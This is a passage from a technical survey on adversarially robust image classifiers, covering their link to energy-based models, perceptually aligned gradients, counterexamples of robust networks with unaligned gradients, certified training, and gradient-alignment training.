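Cross-entropy doesn't determine a classifier's hidden density, so something else must lead a network to learn a good one. Several groups have investigated whether adversarial training does this. It makes new images by following gradients and then corrects the network on them, as does the usual way of training an energy-based model. If the two methods were close enough, an adversarially trained network would learn which images are probable, and its logit gradients would approximate the true scores.

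### How an energy-based model learns

An energy-based model with density $e^{-E(x)}/Z$ learns by maximising the average log-density of real images. The gradient of this average with respect to the weights has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log p(x)] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\nabla_\theta E(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim p}[\nabla_\theta E(\hat{x})]$$

Updating the model's parameters along the gradient of the log-likelihood lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images drawn from the model's own density. The second effect comes from the normalizing constant $Z$.

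Suppose the only possible images are A, B and C. They make up 70%, 30% and 0% of the data, and the model starts by giving each a probability of one third. The update lowers the energy of A in proportion to $0.70 - 0.33 = 0.37$, and raises the energies of B and C in proportion to 0.03 and 0.33. The update is zero only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

For photographs, researchers draw the samples with Langevin dynamics, which repeats the step

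$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \hat{x} - \alpha \nabla_x E(\hat{x}) + \sqrt{2\alpha}\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Each step moves towards lower energy, and the noise $\eta$ keeps the samples from all settling in the nearest local minimum. Sampling the density properly takes very many steps, so in practice researchers stop early. Yin, Li and Rohde (2022), in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, note that the resulting models can generate realistic images, but their energies usually don't reflect the data's density. Adversarial training therefore has to be compared with a method that is only approximate.

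### Where the two methods match

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, based their comparison on a simple identity. If $E(x, y) = -z_y(x)$ is the energy of an image together with its label, and $E(x)$ is the energy of the image alone, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L(x, y) = E(x, y) - E(x)$$

A PGD attack raises this difference by changing the image, and the training update then lowers it at the attacked image $\hat{x}$ by changing the weights:

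| | Energy-based training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | noise or an earlier sample | a training image |
| Direction of the search | lowers $E(x)$ | lowers $E(x)$ and raises $E(x, y)$ |
| Random noise | at every step | at most at the start |
| Distance allowed | unlimited | the perturbation budget |
| Update at the image found | raises $E(\hat{x})$ | raises $E(\hat{x})$ and lowers $E(\hat{x}, y)$ |
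| Update at the real image | lowers its energy | none |

Adversarial training and energy-based training agree only in how they treat $E(x)$. For $E(x, y)$, the energy of an image with its label, adversarial training finds images with high energy and lowers it, while energy-based training finds images with low energy and raises it. Zhu and colleagues argued that both methods still leave the energy low and flat around real images, because energy-based training removes low-energy regions elsewhere and adversarial training removes high-energy regions nearby. When they moved a CIFAR-10 image in two random directions, $E(x, y)$ around it was lower and smoother in an adversarially trained network than in a standard one.

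Even the agreement about $E(x)$ is weak in practice. Zhu and colleagues tracked adversarial training for 50 epochs and found that the updates consistently lowered $E(\hat{x}, y)$, while the change in $E(\hat{x})$ fluctuated around zero. A two-class example suggests why. Suppose the network gives an attacked image of a cat a 10% probability of being a cat. A small update changes the cat and dog logits in proportion to $+0.9$ and $-0.9$, which changes $E(\hat{x})$ in proportion to $-(0.1 \times 0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.9) = +0.72$. If the attack had left the probability at 90%, the logits would change in proportion to $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, and $E(\hat{x})$ in proportion to $-(0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.1) = -0.08$. So the update raises the energy of images that fool the network, as energy-based training would, but lowers the energy of those that don't.

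Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, found a closer correspondence in the equations. Maximum-likelihood training of the joint density of images and labels raises the logit $z_y(x)$ of a real pair and lowers the logit $z_{\hat{y}}(\hat{x})$ of a pair sampled from the model. Wang and colleagues added and subtracted the logit of the correct label at the sampled image:

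$$z_y(x) - z_{\hat{y}}(\hat{x}) = \big[z_y(x) - z_y(\hat{x})\big] + \big[z_y(\hat{x}) - z_{\hat{y}}(\hat{x})\big]$$

The second bracket, averaged over the labels $\hat{y}$ that the model predicts for $\hat{x}$, has the same gradient with respect to the weights as $-L(\hat{x}, y)$. Raising this average is therefore the outer step of adversarial training, with the attacked image in place of a sample. Wang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training is a biased form of maximum-likelihood training. In their analysis, standard training uses real images in place of the samples, so it corrects the network only at real images.

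However, ordinary adversarial training omits the first bracket, which is the only part that can determine which images the model treats as probable. This is because adding a function $g(x)$ to every logit changes the first bracket by $g(x) - g(\hat{x})$ but leaves the second unchanged.

Wang and colleagues suggested that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, makes up for the omission by penalising differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked copy. This penalty, however, depends only on the predicted probabilities, so $g$ cancels there too. The derivation explains why adversarial training resembles energy-based training, but it also shows that adversarial training leaves $g$ unconstrained.

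### Learning where the images are

Yin, Li and Rohde studied a form of adversarial training that does constrain the energy. Their network has one output, $f(x)$, and learns without class labels to distinguish images in a dataset from attacked images taken from elsewhere. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Take real images from the dataset, and other images from a large and varied collection.
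2. Change the other images by following the gradient of $f$ upwards for up to 25 steps, with no limit on the total distance.
3. Update the network to raise $f$ on the real images and lower it on the changed ones.

The changed images collect at false peaks of $f$, and training then removes those peaks. The network compares a single logit with zero, so there is no common function that could be added to all logits without changing the predictions.

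Yin, Li and Rohde proved that at the optimum, the network gives every image that can occur in the dataset a probability of one half of being real, and every other image one half or less. In the three-image example, A and B would get the same output although A is more than twice as common. The network therefore learns which images can occur but not how common each one is. In energy-based training, the updates stop once the samples match the data. Here the corresponding terms have extra weights, $1 - \sigma(f)$ for real images and $\sigma(f)$ for changed ones, where $\sigma$ turns the output into a probability. The weighted terms cancel only when the output is the same throughout the data.

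The weights also keep training stable because they shrink towards zero on images that the network classifies confidently. When Yin, Li and Rohde removed the weights and used the energy-based objective with the same attacks, the outputs grew until they overflowed, even at a learning rate of one millionth.

On CIFAR-10 the method had an Inception Score of 9.10 and an FID of 13.21, slightly better than BigGAN's FID of 14.73 in the same comparison. Adversarial training can therefore produce an energy function good enough to generate images. But the FID improved as the number of attack steps rose from 5 to 25, and was best with the most varied starting images. An ordinary robust classifier is trained only on small perturbations of its own training images, so it gets much less information about the regions of image space between photographs.

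The method also failed at first on celebrity faces. Within a few hundred updates the network separated real faces from changed images perfectly, but the changed images had no recognisable facial features. Yin, Li and Rohde suspected that the network was relying on a few low-level cues to tell them apart. Adding a gradient penalty solved the problem, so here adversarial training needed another form of regularisation before following its gradients produced faces.

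### The energy of attacked images

Another way to test the theory is to measure energies in trained networks. Beadini and Masi (2022) found that PGD attacks can give images a lower energy, and so a higher probability under the model, than natural images have. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) extended the measurements to nine attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network. Untargeted PGD lowered $E(x)$ sharply, a targeted version of PGD raised it, and the Carlini–Wagner attack hardly changed it.

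Mirza and colleagues explained the difference with the identity $L = E(x, y) - E(x)$. Raising the loss favours a lower $E(x)$, while lowering the loss for a target label favours a higher one. But the signs alone don't determine how an attack changes the energy. With only two classes, an attack away from "cat" and an attack towards "dog" move the image in the same direction, so they must have the same effect on its energy.

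The result also depends on the part of the logits that the labels do not determine. In the previous section's two one-dimensional classifiers, which give identical probabilities, an attack might move a cat from $x = 1$ to $x = -3$. The energy $E(x)$ then falls from $-1.13$ to $-3.00$ if the logits are $x$ and $-x$, but rises from $-0.13$ to $2.00$ if they are the true log-densities. The attacked image is more probable than the original in the first hidden model and less probable in the second. Low energy is therefore weak evidence that an attacked image resembles real data.

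Attacks change the energy much less in robust networks. Mirza and colleagues compared eight networks whose accuracy under attack ranged from 49% to 71%, and found that the difference in $E(x)$ between natural and attacked images tended to be closer to zero in the more robust ones. During PGD training, this difference stayed small at first, then widened abruptly when robustness on test images began to decline, a problem known as robust overfitting. *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* uses the same difference to study catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones.

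Mirza and colleagues gave high-energy images more weight in training, which improved robustness only a little. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was 49.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 49.5% and 24.3% for TRADES.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, found the same relationship across different kinds of training. The average energy difference between an image and its attacked copy was 10.18 for a standard network, 5.93 for the joint energy-based model of Grathwohl and colleagues and 1.46 for a PGD-trained network. The three models' accuracy under PGD was 0.06%, 7.3% and 55.1%, respectively. However, the energy Jiang and colleagues plotted was $E(x, y)$, which is the correct class's logit with its sign reversed. A network is robust largely because attacks can't lower that logit much, so a small energy difference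 is nearly the same thing as robustness.

Jiang and colleagues' comparison with generated images is a better test, because samples from a model that had learned the true density would have the same distribution of energies as real images. They found that joint energy-based models came much closer to this than adversarially trained networks did. Adversarial training had mainly brought the energies of attacked images close to those of real ones, as Zhu and colleagues described, which isn't the same as fitting a density.

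### Samplers and starting points

The theory also suggests better ways to generate images. Santurkar and colleagues followed the gradient of a class's log-probability, which lowers $E(x, y)$ but raises $E(x)$, so the image becomes less probable under the hidden density. Wang and colleagues tried removing the second effect, then reversing it. They used Santurkar and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and added a little noise at each step:

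| Energies the step lowers or raises | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| lowers $E(x, y)$, raises $E(x)$ | 9.26 | 56.7 |
| lowers $E(x, y)$ only | 9.77 | 56.3 |
| lowers both | 9.80 | 55.9 |

The order matches the theory, but the differences are small. The same network had an Inception Score of 7.5 in Santurkar and colleagues' original experiment, so other sampling settings mattered more than the treatment of $E(x)$. Wang and colleagues' comparison included a diffusion model with a similar Inception Score (9.46) and a far better FID (3.17). They attributed their own high FIDs to flaws in the local detail of images that looked realistic overall.

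Zhu and colleagues also got better-looking images by dropping $E(x)$ from the step, but gave a different reason. They thought $E(x)$ was poorly trained and likely to add noise unrelated to the class. If so, lowering $E(x)$ should not help either, whereas Wang and colleagues expected it to help. The FID improved by only 0.4, too little to decide between the two explanations.

The choice of starting image makes a much larger difference. Mirza and colleagues generated CIFAR-10 images from one robust network, which was trained with an $L_\infty$ budget and millions of additional images from a diffusion model. Starting from random noise gave an Inception Score of 1.82, where 1 is the minimum, and an FID of 357. Starting from samples of a Gaussian fitted to each class gave an Inception Score of 7.18 and an FID of 65.

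They also proposed starting from a random mixture of each class's principal components, the main ways in which its images vary, and adding momentum so that small steps build up speed. With a network trained under an $L_2$ budget, this produced their best Inception Score, 8.97, with an FID of 30.7. But the Gaussian start had a better FID with both this network (27.7) and the $L_\infty$ network.

Some dependence on the starting point is normal for energy-based models too, because only a sampler that runs long enough produces the same distribution of images from any start. But the joint model of Grathwohl and colleagues also starts from random noise, and its images are far better than the robust classifier's. The robust classifier's failure from noise suggests that its energy is informative only near images that already have roughly the right colours and layout. Most of the images that Salvatore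 and colleagues generated from noise were unrecognisable, which also supports this explanation.

More robust networks were not consistently better generators either. Mirza and colleagues used their own sampler on four networks trained with an $L_\infty$ budget:

| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.3% | 7.96 | 72.2 |
| TRADES | 53.1% | 7.19 | 72.5 |
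| MART, which emphasises misclassified images | 56.3% | 8.11 | 67.0 |
| TRADES with diffusion-generated images | 70.7% | 7.66 | 97.4 |

With an $L_2$ budget the order was different. The network trained on diffusion-generated images had an FID of 30.7, compared with 45.2 for the PGD-trained one. The networks differ in training data and design as well as robustness, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one. It does show that a classifier can become much more robust without becoming a better generator.

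### Models that classify, resist attacks and generate

If adversarial training lacks a term for the density of images, the obvious remedy is to add one. Zhu and colleagues did this in a method they called joint energy adversarial training. Its attack raises $E(x, y)$ directly, and its training loss adds $-\log p(x)$, which they estimated with Langevin samples. They compared it with the joint model of Grathwohl and colleagues under a 20-step $L_\infty$ attack of 8 brightness levels:

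| CIFAR-10 model | Unperturbed images | Under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 60.9 |
| Joint energy-based model | 92.9% | 6.1% | 38.4 |
| Joint energy adversarial training | 85.2% | 30.6% | 38.2 |

The first row combines Mądry and colleagues' accuracies with an FID that Zhu and colleagues reported for another adversarially trained network, so it is only a rough guide. Adding the density term to adversarial training improved the images considerably but reduced robustness somewhat.

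Zhu and colleagues also evaluated the score-matching objective for each logit, where lower values should mean a better fit to the data. It was 6.97 for a standard network, 2.83 after adversarial training, 0.33 for the joint energy-based model and 0.023 for their own model. But a completely flat logit would score 0, lower than all four, so the measurements show that the energy became flatter but don't establish that it matches the density of real images.

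Jiang and colleagues went further in 2025 by modelling real images, attacked images and labels together. Their attack searches near each real image for a point of higher energy, and training then reduces the energy difference between the two. A separate term lowers the energy of real images relative to Langevin samples, as in ordinary energy-based training. Under AutoAttack, their networks correctly classified 68.8% of images from CIFAR-10, 35.6% from CIFAR-100 and 32.4% from a subset of ImageNet. They report that accuracy on unperturbed images stayed close to that of the joint energy-based models they built on, and that the quality of generated images was competitive.

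The AutoAttack result on CIFAR-10 is almost 11 percentage points above that of the best adversarial training method in the comparison, though slightly below the 70.7% of the network trained on diffusion-generated images. It is also higher than the 66.1% reported for the proposed method under PGD. AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if all its attacks fail, so accuracy is normally lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Unless the two figures come from different networks or settings, the PGD result casts some doubt on the AutoAttack one.

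Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, aimed for the same combination without Langevin sampling, which tends to make training unstable. They used ordinary adversarial training to learn the class labels. To learn the density, they trained the network to distinguish real images from images made by PGD, much as Yin, Li and Rohde did.

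Both 2025 methods need a separate generative term alongside robust classification. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that adversarial training already fits an energy-based model, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that adversarial training and energy-based training are similar enough to combine.

### Robustness without attacks in training

Perceptually aligned gradients also appear in networks trained without adversarial examples. Zhu and colleagues extended their explanation to networks trained with random noise, which they treated as a blind attack that sometimes raises the energy by chance. They trained three classifiers, each on images with a different level of Gaussian noise, and all three had nearly the same accuracy on unperturbed images. Following the gradients produced recognisable cars, birds and ships for the classifier trained with the strongest noise, but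 it was hard to make out any objects for the one trained with the weakest. They argued that stronger noise is needed because random noise is an inefficient way to find high-energy images.

This agrees with Kaur and colleagues' results for smoothed networks, but little of the correspondence with energy-based training remains. Random noise isn't chosen to lower $E(x)$, so the noisy images can't serve as samples from the model. The denoising formula in the previous section explains the same pictures without the comparison to energy-based training. The energy-based account explains even less about gradient penalties, which use no altered images, or about Serrurier and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz networks, whose design limits the gradient.

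There is better evidence for the reverse, that learning a density improves robustness. In *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models*, Du and Mordatch (2019) trained an energy-based model for each CIFAR-10 class without adversarial examples and classified images by choosing the class with the lowest energy. This classifier was only 49.6% accurate on unperturbed images, but it did better than Mądry and colleagues' network under $L_\infty$ attacks larger than 13 brightness levels. It took ten sampling steps before each classification, which may have made its gradients less useful to an attacker. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a more recent joint energy-based model, also trained without attacks, classified 43.6% of images correctly under PGD, not far below the 55.1% of their PGD-trained network. Mirza and colleagues list the joint energy-based model's FID as 9.4, far better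 than that of any ordinary robust classifier they tested.

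## Robust classifiers whose gradients are not aligned

The explanations so far all start from robust networks whose gradients show objects. Kaur and colleagues asked whether every robust classifier has such gradients, and one can construct simple robust classifiers that don't. Trained networks are harder to judge, because a meaningless gradient can also indicate that the network isn't really robust.

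### Adding static to the logits

Take an adversarially trained network and a fixed image of static, $n$, with length 1. Then add the same function to all the logits:

$$z_i'(x) = z_i(x) + c\; n \cdot x$$

The softmax cancels the added term, so the new network gives every image, attacked or not, the same probabilities as the old one. It is therefore equally robust in any norm and at any perturbation size. But each logit gradient is now $\nabla_x z_i + c\,n$. If $c$ is large enough, the logit gradient of every class at every image looks like the same noise.

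This counterexample does not apply to the gradients of the loss, the probabilities, the log-probabilities or the gap between two logits, because the added term cancels in each of them. Kaur and colleagues' procedure for drawing images would now produce static because it raises a logit, while Santurkar and colleagues' procedure would produce the same pictures as before because it reduces the cross-entropy.

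Bojan and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier's gradients are hard to manipulate arbitrarily because the attacks used in training depend on them. This can't be true of logit gradients, because adding the same input-dependent term to every logit changes those gradients without changing the cross-entropy gradient that PGD uses. The method Bojan and colleagues use follows a log-probability gradient, so the added term would not affect it. Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce a large term of this kind, because weight decay tends to keep the sum of the logits nearly constant. The counterexample mainly shows that researchers who make claims about aligned gradients need to specify which output they mean.

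Loss gradients are not safe from a related construction, based on the ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret described. Give each logit its own image of static, $n_i$, and add

$$0.001\, \sin(10^6\; n_i \cdot x)$$

Adding the ripples changes the gap between any two logits by at most 0.002. The network therefore keeps its label under attack wherever the winning logit leads by more than 0.002 throughout the perturbation budget. But the slope of each ripple can be as large as 1,000, so the loss gradient is mostly noise at most images. Robustness limits how much the output changes over a certain distance, but it does little to limit the slope at a single point.

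Randomized smoothing and gradient penalties suppress such a ripple. Adversarial training does not explicitly penalize the ripple, though it tends to make networks smoother.

### A dot in the corner

A robust gradient can also be perfectly clear and still contain no object. Suppose a dataset consists of grey photographs of cats and dogs, 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Someone has painted the top-left pixel white in every cat photograph and black in every dog photograph. The linear classifier

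$$f(x) = x_1 - 0.5$$

labels them all correctly. Its output is 0.5 or $-0.5$ and its gradient has length 1, so every photograph has a margin of 0.5. No $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ change smaller than 0.5 can alter a label, and the common $L_\infty$ budget of 8 brightness levels is only 0.03. The gradient is one white dot on a blank background.

Training would favour this classifier if the average cat photograph and the average dog photograph were identical outside the corner. Weight on any other pixel would then make the output vary more without increasing the average difference between the classes, and would give an attacker another pixel to exploit. Among weight vectors of a given $L_2$ length, the one with all its weight on the corner would have the lowest average cross-entropy, both without an attack and under an attack that the classifier can withstand.

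The margin explanation does little to account for the dot. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel removes the bias, so the margin equals the image's length times the cosine of its angle with the gradient. If a typical pixel is 0.25 from mid-grey, the image has length 8, and a margin of 0.5 requires a cosine of only 0.06, or an angle of 86 degrees. The formula holds, but at practical perturbation budgets it doesn't require the gradient to visibly resemble the image.

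The dot is what one would expect if robust training discards whatever a small perturbation can erase. The painted pixel survives, like the strong feature in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, and under that argument the surviving feature need not be part of an animal.

If the logits contained a good hidden model of the data, their gradients would show the animal as well, because a density must account for every pixel. But the classifier can be accurate without such a model. Adversarial training wouldn't supply one either, since attacks of 8 brightness levels leave a white corner almost white, so the training doesn't push the network to learn about the animal.

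Some researchers could still call this gradient aligned. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesised that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold and so highlight only discriminative parts of the input. The painted pixel is discriminative, and the gradient highlights nothing else. Someone who knew how the dataset was made would also recognise that the dot marks a cat. The gradient is unaligned only if "aligned" means that people can see the animal in it.

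However, their hypothesis is not entirely clear about this case. If the corner is always exactly black or white, making it slightly grey produces an image that never occurs in the data, so the whole gradient points off the manifold. If the corner's brightness varied a little, the same gradient would lie along the manifold. The classifier and its gradient are the same in both cases, so lying along the manifold and highlighting discriminative features are different properties.

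The example also depends on the norm. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget above 0.5 can change the label by using all of it on the corner, so a classifier trained at that budget would have to use the animal as well. An $L_\infty$ attacker would need a budget of about 128 brightness levels to change the label this way. Training with the usual $L_\infty$ budget therefore lets a classifier rely on small, high-contrast cues that $L_2$ training can rule out. This may partly explain why Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from $L_\infty$-trained networks had a weaker effect on people.

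### Horses and blue sky

Santurkar and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers to distinguish photographs of horses and zebras, then followed the gradients to turn each animal into the other. When training used an $L_2$ budget of 5, this added or removed stripes. When it used an $L_\infty$ budget, the results were not plausible. That network seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, so following its gradients did not turn a zebra into a plausible horse.

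They attributed the failure to the simplicity of the task. A network that only has to separate two classes may rely on the background and never learn what the animals look like. They suggested training on richer datasets. The robust classifier they used to turn horses into zebras had been trained on all of ImageNet, where zebras are one of 1,000 classes.

The corner example doesn't explain why only the $L_\infty$ network failed. Making 10,000 pixels bluer by 0.3 is an $L_2$ change of 30, six times the budget of the $L_2$ network, so a patch of sky could have remained a usable cue under that training too. Santurkar and colleagues showed this failure in a few images produced by following the gradients. They did not show the gradients themselves or report how robust either network was. The failure is still the clearest example from a trained network of a gradient that leads to something people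 can recognise but that isn't the object.

$L_\infty$ training doesn't always have this effect. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a shared space, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4 brightness levels. They then started from noisy grey images and followed the gradient that increased their similarity to a photograph in that space. The robust version recovered the photograph's subject, colours and layout, even though it represents each image with only 640 numbers, while the original CLIP produced noise. The robust version also produced recognisable subjects when a caption was used in place of the photograph.

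How robust the network is seems to matter as well. Salvatore and colleagues illustrated the images that four CIFAR-10 networks produce from pure noise, all judged by the same $L_\infty$ budget of 8 levels:

| Accuracy under attack | Classes with recognisable images |
|---|---|
| 0% | none |
| 43% | none |
| 60% | dog, horse |
| 71% | dog, horse, deer |

The network with 43% accuracy is a counterexample to the claim that any robust network can be used to draw a class. Its robustness was measured with AutoAttack, on which standard networks score zero. But drawing a class from noise is a hard test, and these pictures don't show whether the network's gradient traces the object in a photograph.

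### Certified training

A proof of robustness shows that no adversarial example exists within the allowed changes, whereas an attack may just fail to find one. One way to get a proof is to pass intervals through the network instead of single numbers. If each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$, each neuron in the first layer has an interval of possible values. These intervals are used to compute intervals for the second layer, and so on up to the logits. No allowed change can alter the label if the correct logit's lower bound is above every other logit's upper bound. Certified training uses these bounds in the loss.

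The intervals are often too wide. If two neurons both equal the same pixel $x$, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats them as varying independently by up to $\varepsilon$ and gives a range from $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$. Training with such bounds therefore penalises useful combinations of neurons that are safe, which might make a network ignore more of its input than robustness requires.

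Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, found signs of this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each proof, they chose the neuron in the second-to-last layer that mattered most to it, and averaged that neuron's input gradient over 100 random points within the perturbation budget. With standard training, the maps included parts of the background. PGD training removed some of the background. Training with interval bounds (CROWN-IBP) removed most of it, but also left out meaningful parts of the object. A method that combines attacks with certified bounds kept more of the object.

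On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, Banerjee and colleagues proved the interval-trained network robust on 410 of 500 test images and the PGD-trained network robust on 163. The network with more provable robustness thus had the less complete maps. They also found that training with a larger budget made the most important neuron respond to less of the image, for both PGD training and the combined method.

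Each of these maps shows a single neuron, but the proofs for the interval-trained MNIST network used about six neurons on average, so the other neurons may respond to the parts missing from a given map. The comparison is also visual and covers a few example images. It suggests that certified training can produce incomplete gradients, not that they look like noise. Randomized smoothing also gives provable robustness, and Kaur and colleagues got recognisable images from it, so provable robustness and alignment do not conflict in general.

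### Transformers and vision-language models

Most of the evidence for aligned gradients comes from convolutional networks, which process an image through small overlapping windows. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut the image into separate square patches, and these patches can show up in their gradients. When Croce and colleagues reconstructed photographs with a robust transformer, the results had features of the originals but often also showed a pattern of squares. Their robust convolutional networks didn't produce this pattern.

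Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, measured single gradients in 38 networks, including vision-language models that answer questions about images. They took the gradient of the loss for each network's own answer, kept mainly its signs, and compared the strongest edges in the result with those in the image. They then checked how often the more robust of two networks also had the better-aligned gradient, where guessing would be right half the time. Using photographs of faces and places, they got these averages:

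| Networks | Number | Pairs in the right order | After shuffling the gradient's pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, $L_2$ attacks | 13 | 96% | 79% |
| Image classifiers, $L_\infty$ attacks | 14 | 87% | 78% |
| CLIP-type classifiers, $L_\infty$ attacks | 7 | 78% | 48% |
| Question-answering models, $L_\infty$ attacks | 5 | 73% | 44% |

Robustness and alignment therefore usually go together in large recent models too, though less closely than in ordinary classifiers. Shuffling the pixels destroys any outline, yet lowers the agreement for $L_\infty$ classifiers only from 87% to 78%. Much of the agreement in that group must come from statistics of the gradient unrelated to its shape. We also can't tell from the rows whether $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ training gives better gradients, and Wang and colleagues rule out comparisons between groups.

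Among the CLIP-type classifiers, most of the disagreement between the robustness and alignment rankings comes from one large vision transformer, which ranked first of seven under a 50-step PGD attack but usually fifth on alignment. If it had also ranked fifth under attack, agreement between the rankings on the face photographs would have risen from 80% to 97%.

This network is a possible counterexample, but not yet a convincing one. Ranking fifth doesn't mean its gradients look like noise, and PGD was the only attack reported for this group. The measure may also underrate transformers. Wang and colleagues found that two transformer designs had patchy gradients, while a third, which uses shifting windows, had gradients as continuous as those of convolutional networks. A person might still recognise an object in a patchy gradient that matches few of the image's edges. The result does suggest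 that a gradient's appearance depends on the network's design as well as its robustness.

A model with poor gradients can also produce good images. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) notes that an earlier method for generating images with CLIP relied heavily on combining many altered views of each image, and concludes that the gradient for a single view wasn't informative enough to produce realistic images. Using a similar technique, Croce and colleagues got meaningful images even from the original, non-robust CLIP, though they were worse than those from the robust versions.

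### Cleaning the image first

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and use a diffusion model to clean each image before classifying it. The cleaning is meant to remove adversarial perturbations along with other noise. Such a system has two relevant gradients, the classifier's own gradient and the gradient of the whole system with respect to the original image.

Suppose again that all natural images lie in the plane where the third coordinate is 0, and that a standard classifier has the gradient $(1, 0, 3)$. An ideal cleaner sets the third coordinate of each input to zero before classification. By the chain rule, the gradient of the cleaner and classifier together is $(1, 0, 0)$, which lies entirely in the plane, although the classifier's own gradient still points mostly out of it. The combined system resists every perturbation out of the plane, even though the classifier is unchanged.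 This defence would be a counterexample only if one looked at the classifier's gradient instead of the whole system's.

The argument is only suggestive for real photographs. A diffusion model adds random noise and removes it in many small steps, so the system's gradient varies from run to run and takes a lot of computation. Even a perfect cleaner would keep every direction in which natural images vary, including changes to the background. The calculation doesn't establish that a person would see an object in the result.

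### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

PGD needs a useful gradient to find adversarial examples, so a network can seem robust just because its gradient is useless. Its gradients would look meaningless, and one might mistake it for a robust network whose gradients are not aligned.

The four-pixel classifier from the beginning illustrates this. Its cat logit was 0.6, and an $L_\infty$ change of 0.12 was enough to reach the boundary. Multiplying both logits by 1,000 doesn't change any label or move the boundary, but it lowers the probability of dog to about $e^{-600}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. The computed loss gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD with a budget of 0.13 would almost always fail, even though a single step of that size against the signs of the weights still changes the label. An attacker can avoid the problem by following the gradient of the difference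 between the logits instead of the gradient of the loss.

The added logit term can mislead an attacker in a similar way. With $10x_4$ added to both logits, an attacker who lowers only the cat logit uses most of the $L_2$ budget on the fourth pixel, which doesn't affect the decision. This attack needs a change of 0.70 to reach the boundary, while the best attack still needs only 0.2, so the classifier would seem more than three times as robust as it is.

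Croce and colleagues ran three checks for this kind of error on their robust networks. Large enough perturbations reduced accuracy to zero, as they must when an attacker can replace the whole image. Adding more attack steps made little difference. A random-search attack, which uses no gradients, did no better than the gradient-based attacks. A network with useless gradients would probably fail at least one of these checks.

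By this standard, the shifted logits and the painted corner are real counterexamples, because their robustness can be calculated exactly. The interval-trained networks are provably robust on many images, but their gradients are only partly misaligned. The CIFAR-10 network with 43% accuracy probably isn't falsely robust, because AutoAttack includes a search that doesn't use gradients. The evidence is weaker for the transformer that ranked fifth on alignment, and the published results for the horse classifier don't include a robustness test.

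Robustness therefore doesn't guarantee alignment, and for the gradients of single logits the two can be completely independent. But if a network trained on varied photographs withstands perturbations large enough to erase faint patterns, and isn't so robust that its accuracy collapses, its loss and log-probability gradients usually show visible features that predict the label in its training data. These are mostly parts of the object, but they can also be background, such as a patch of sky.

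## Whether aligned gradients make a classifier robust

Robust training tends to produce aligned gradients, but this doesn't show whether the alignment contributes to the robustness. One way to find out is to train a network to have aligned gradients, without using attacks, and then attack it. If the network is as fragile as a standard one, alignment is only a by-product of robust training. If it resists the attacks, alignment may be a cause, although the training may also have changed something else, such as the network's smoothness.

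Alignment alone can't guarantee robustness. Suppose a cat image and a dog image are 10 units apart, and a linear classifier's gradient points exactly from the dog to the cat. If the decision boundary crosses the line between them 0.01 from the cat, the classifier labels both images correctly, but a change just over 0.01 in size can make it misclassify the cat as a dog. But ordinary training would push the boundary towards the middle, and the margin, which is an image's distance from the boundary, then depends on the gradient's direction. If the boundary is halfway between the two images, each image's margin is 5 times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line joining them. A cosine of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.5, and perfect alignment gives 5.

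So there is some reason to expect that aligning a classifier's gradients would make it more robust. But a deep network's gradient can change completely within a short distance of an image, so experiments are needed to find out whether alignment helps deep networks.

### Training the direction of the gradient

Ganz and colleagues added a term to the cross-entropy that compares the gradient of every logit with a target picture $g(x, t)$ for that class:

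$$L(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{C} \Big[ 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x z_t(x),\; g(x, t)\big) \Big]$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the target point the same way, whatever their lengths. Since nobody knows the correct target for a photograph, they tried four kinds:

- **One image:** They picked one training image $r_t$ from each class and used $r_t - x$, the direction from the current image to the chosen one.
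- **Class mean:** They replaced $r_t$ with the average of all training images in the class.
- **Nearest neighbour:** They replaced $r_t$ with the image closest to $x$ in pixel distance, out of a limited sample from the class.
- **Diffusion score:** They subtracted the score for images in general from the score for class $t$, using a diffusion model to estimate both.

They computed all the targets in advance and trained the classifier only on ordinary images, with the usual random crops and flips, and never on noisy or attacked ones.

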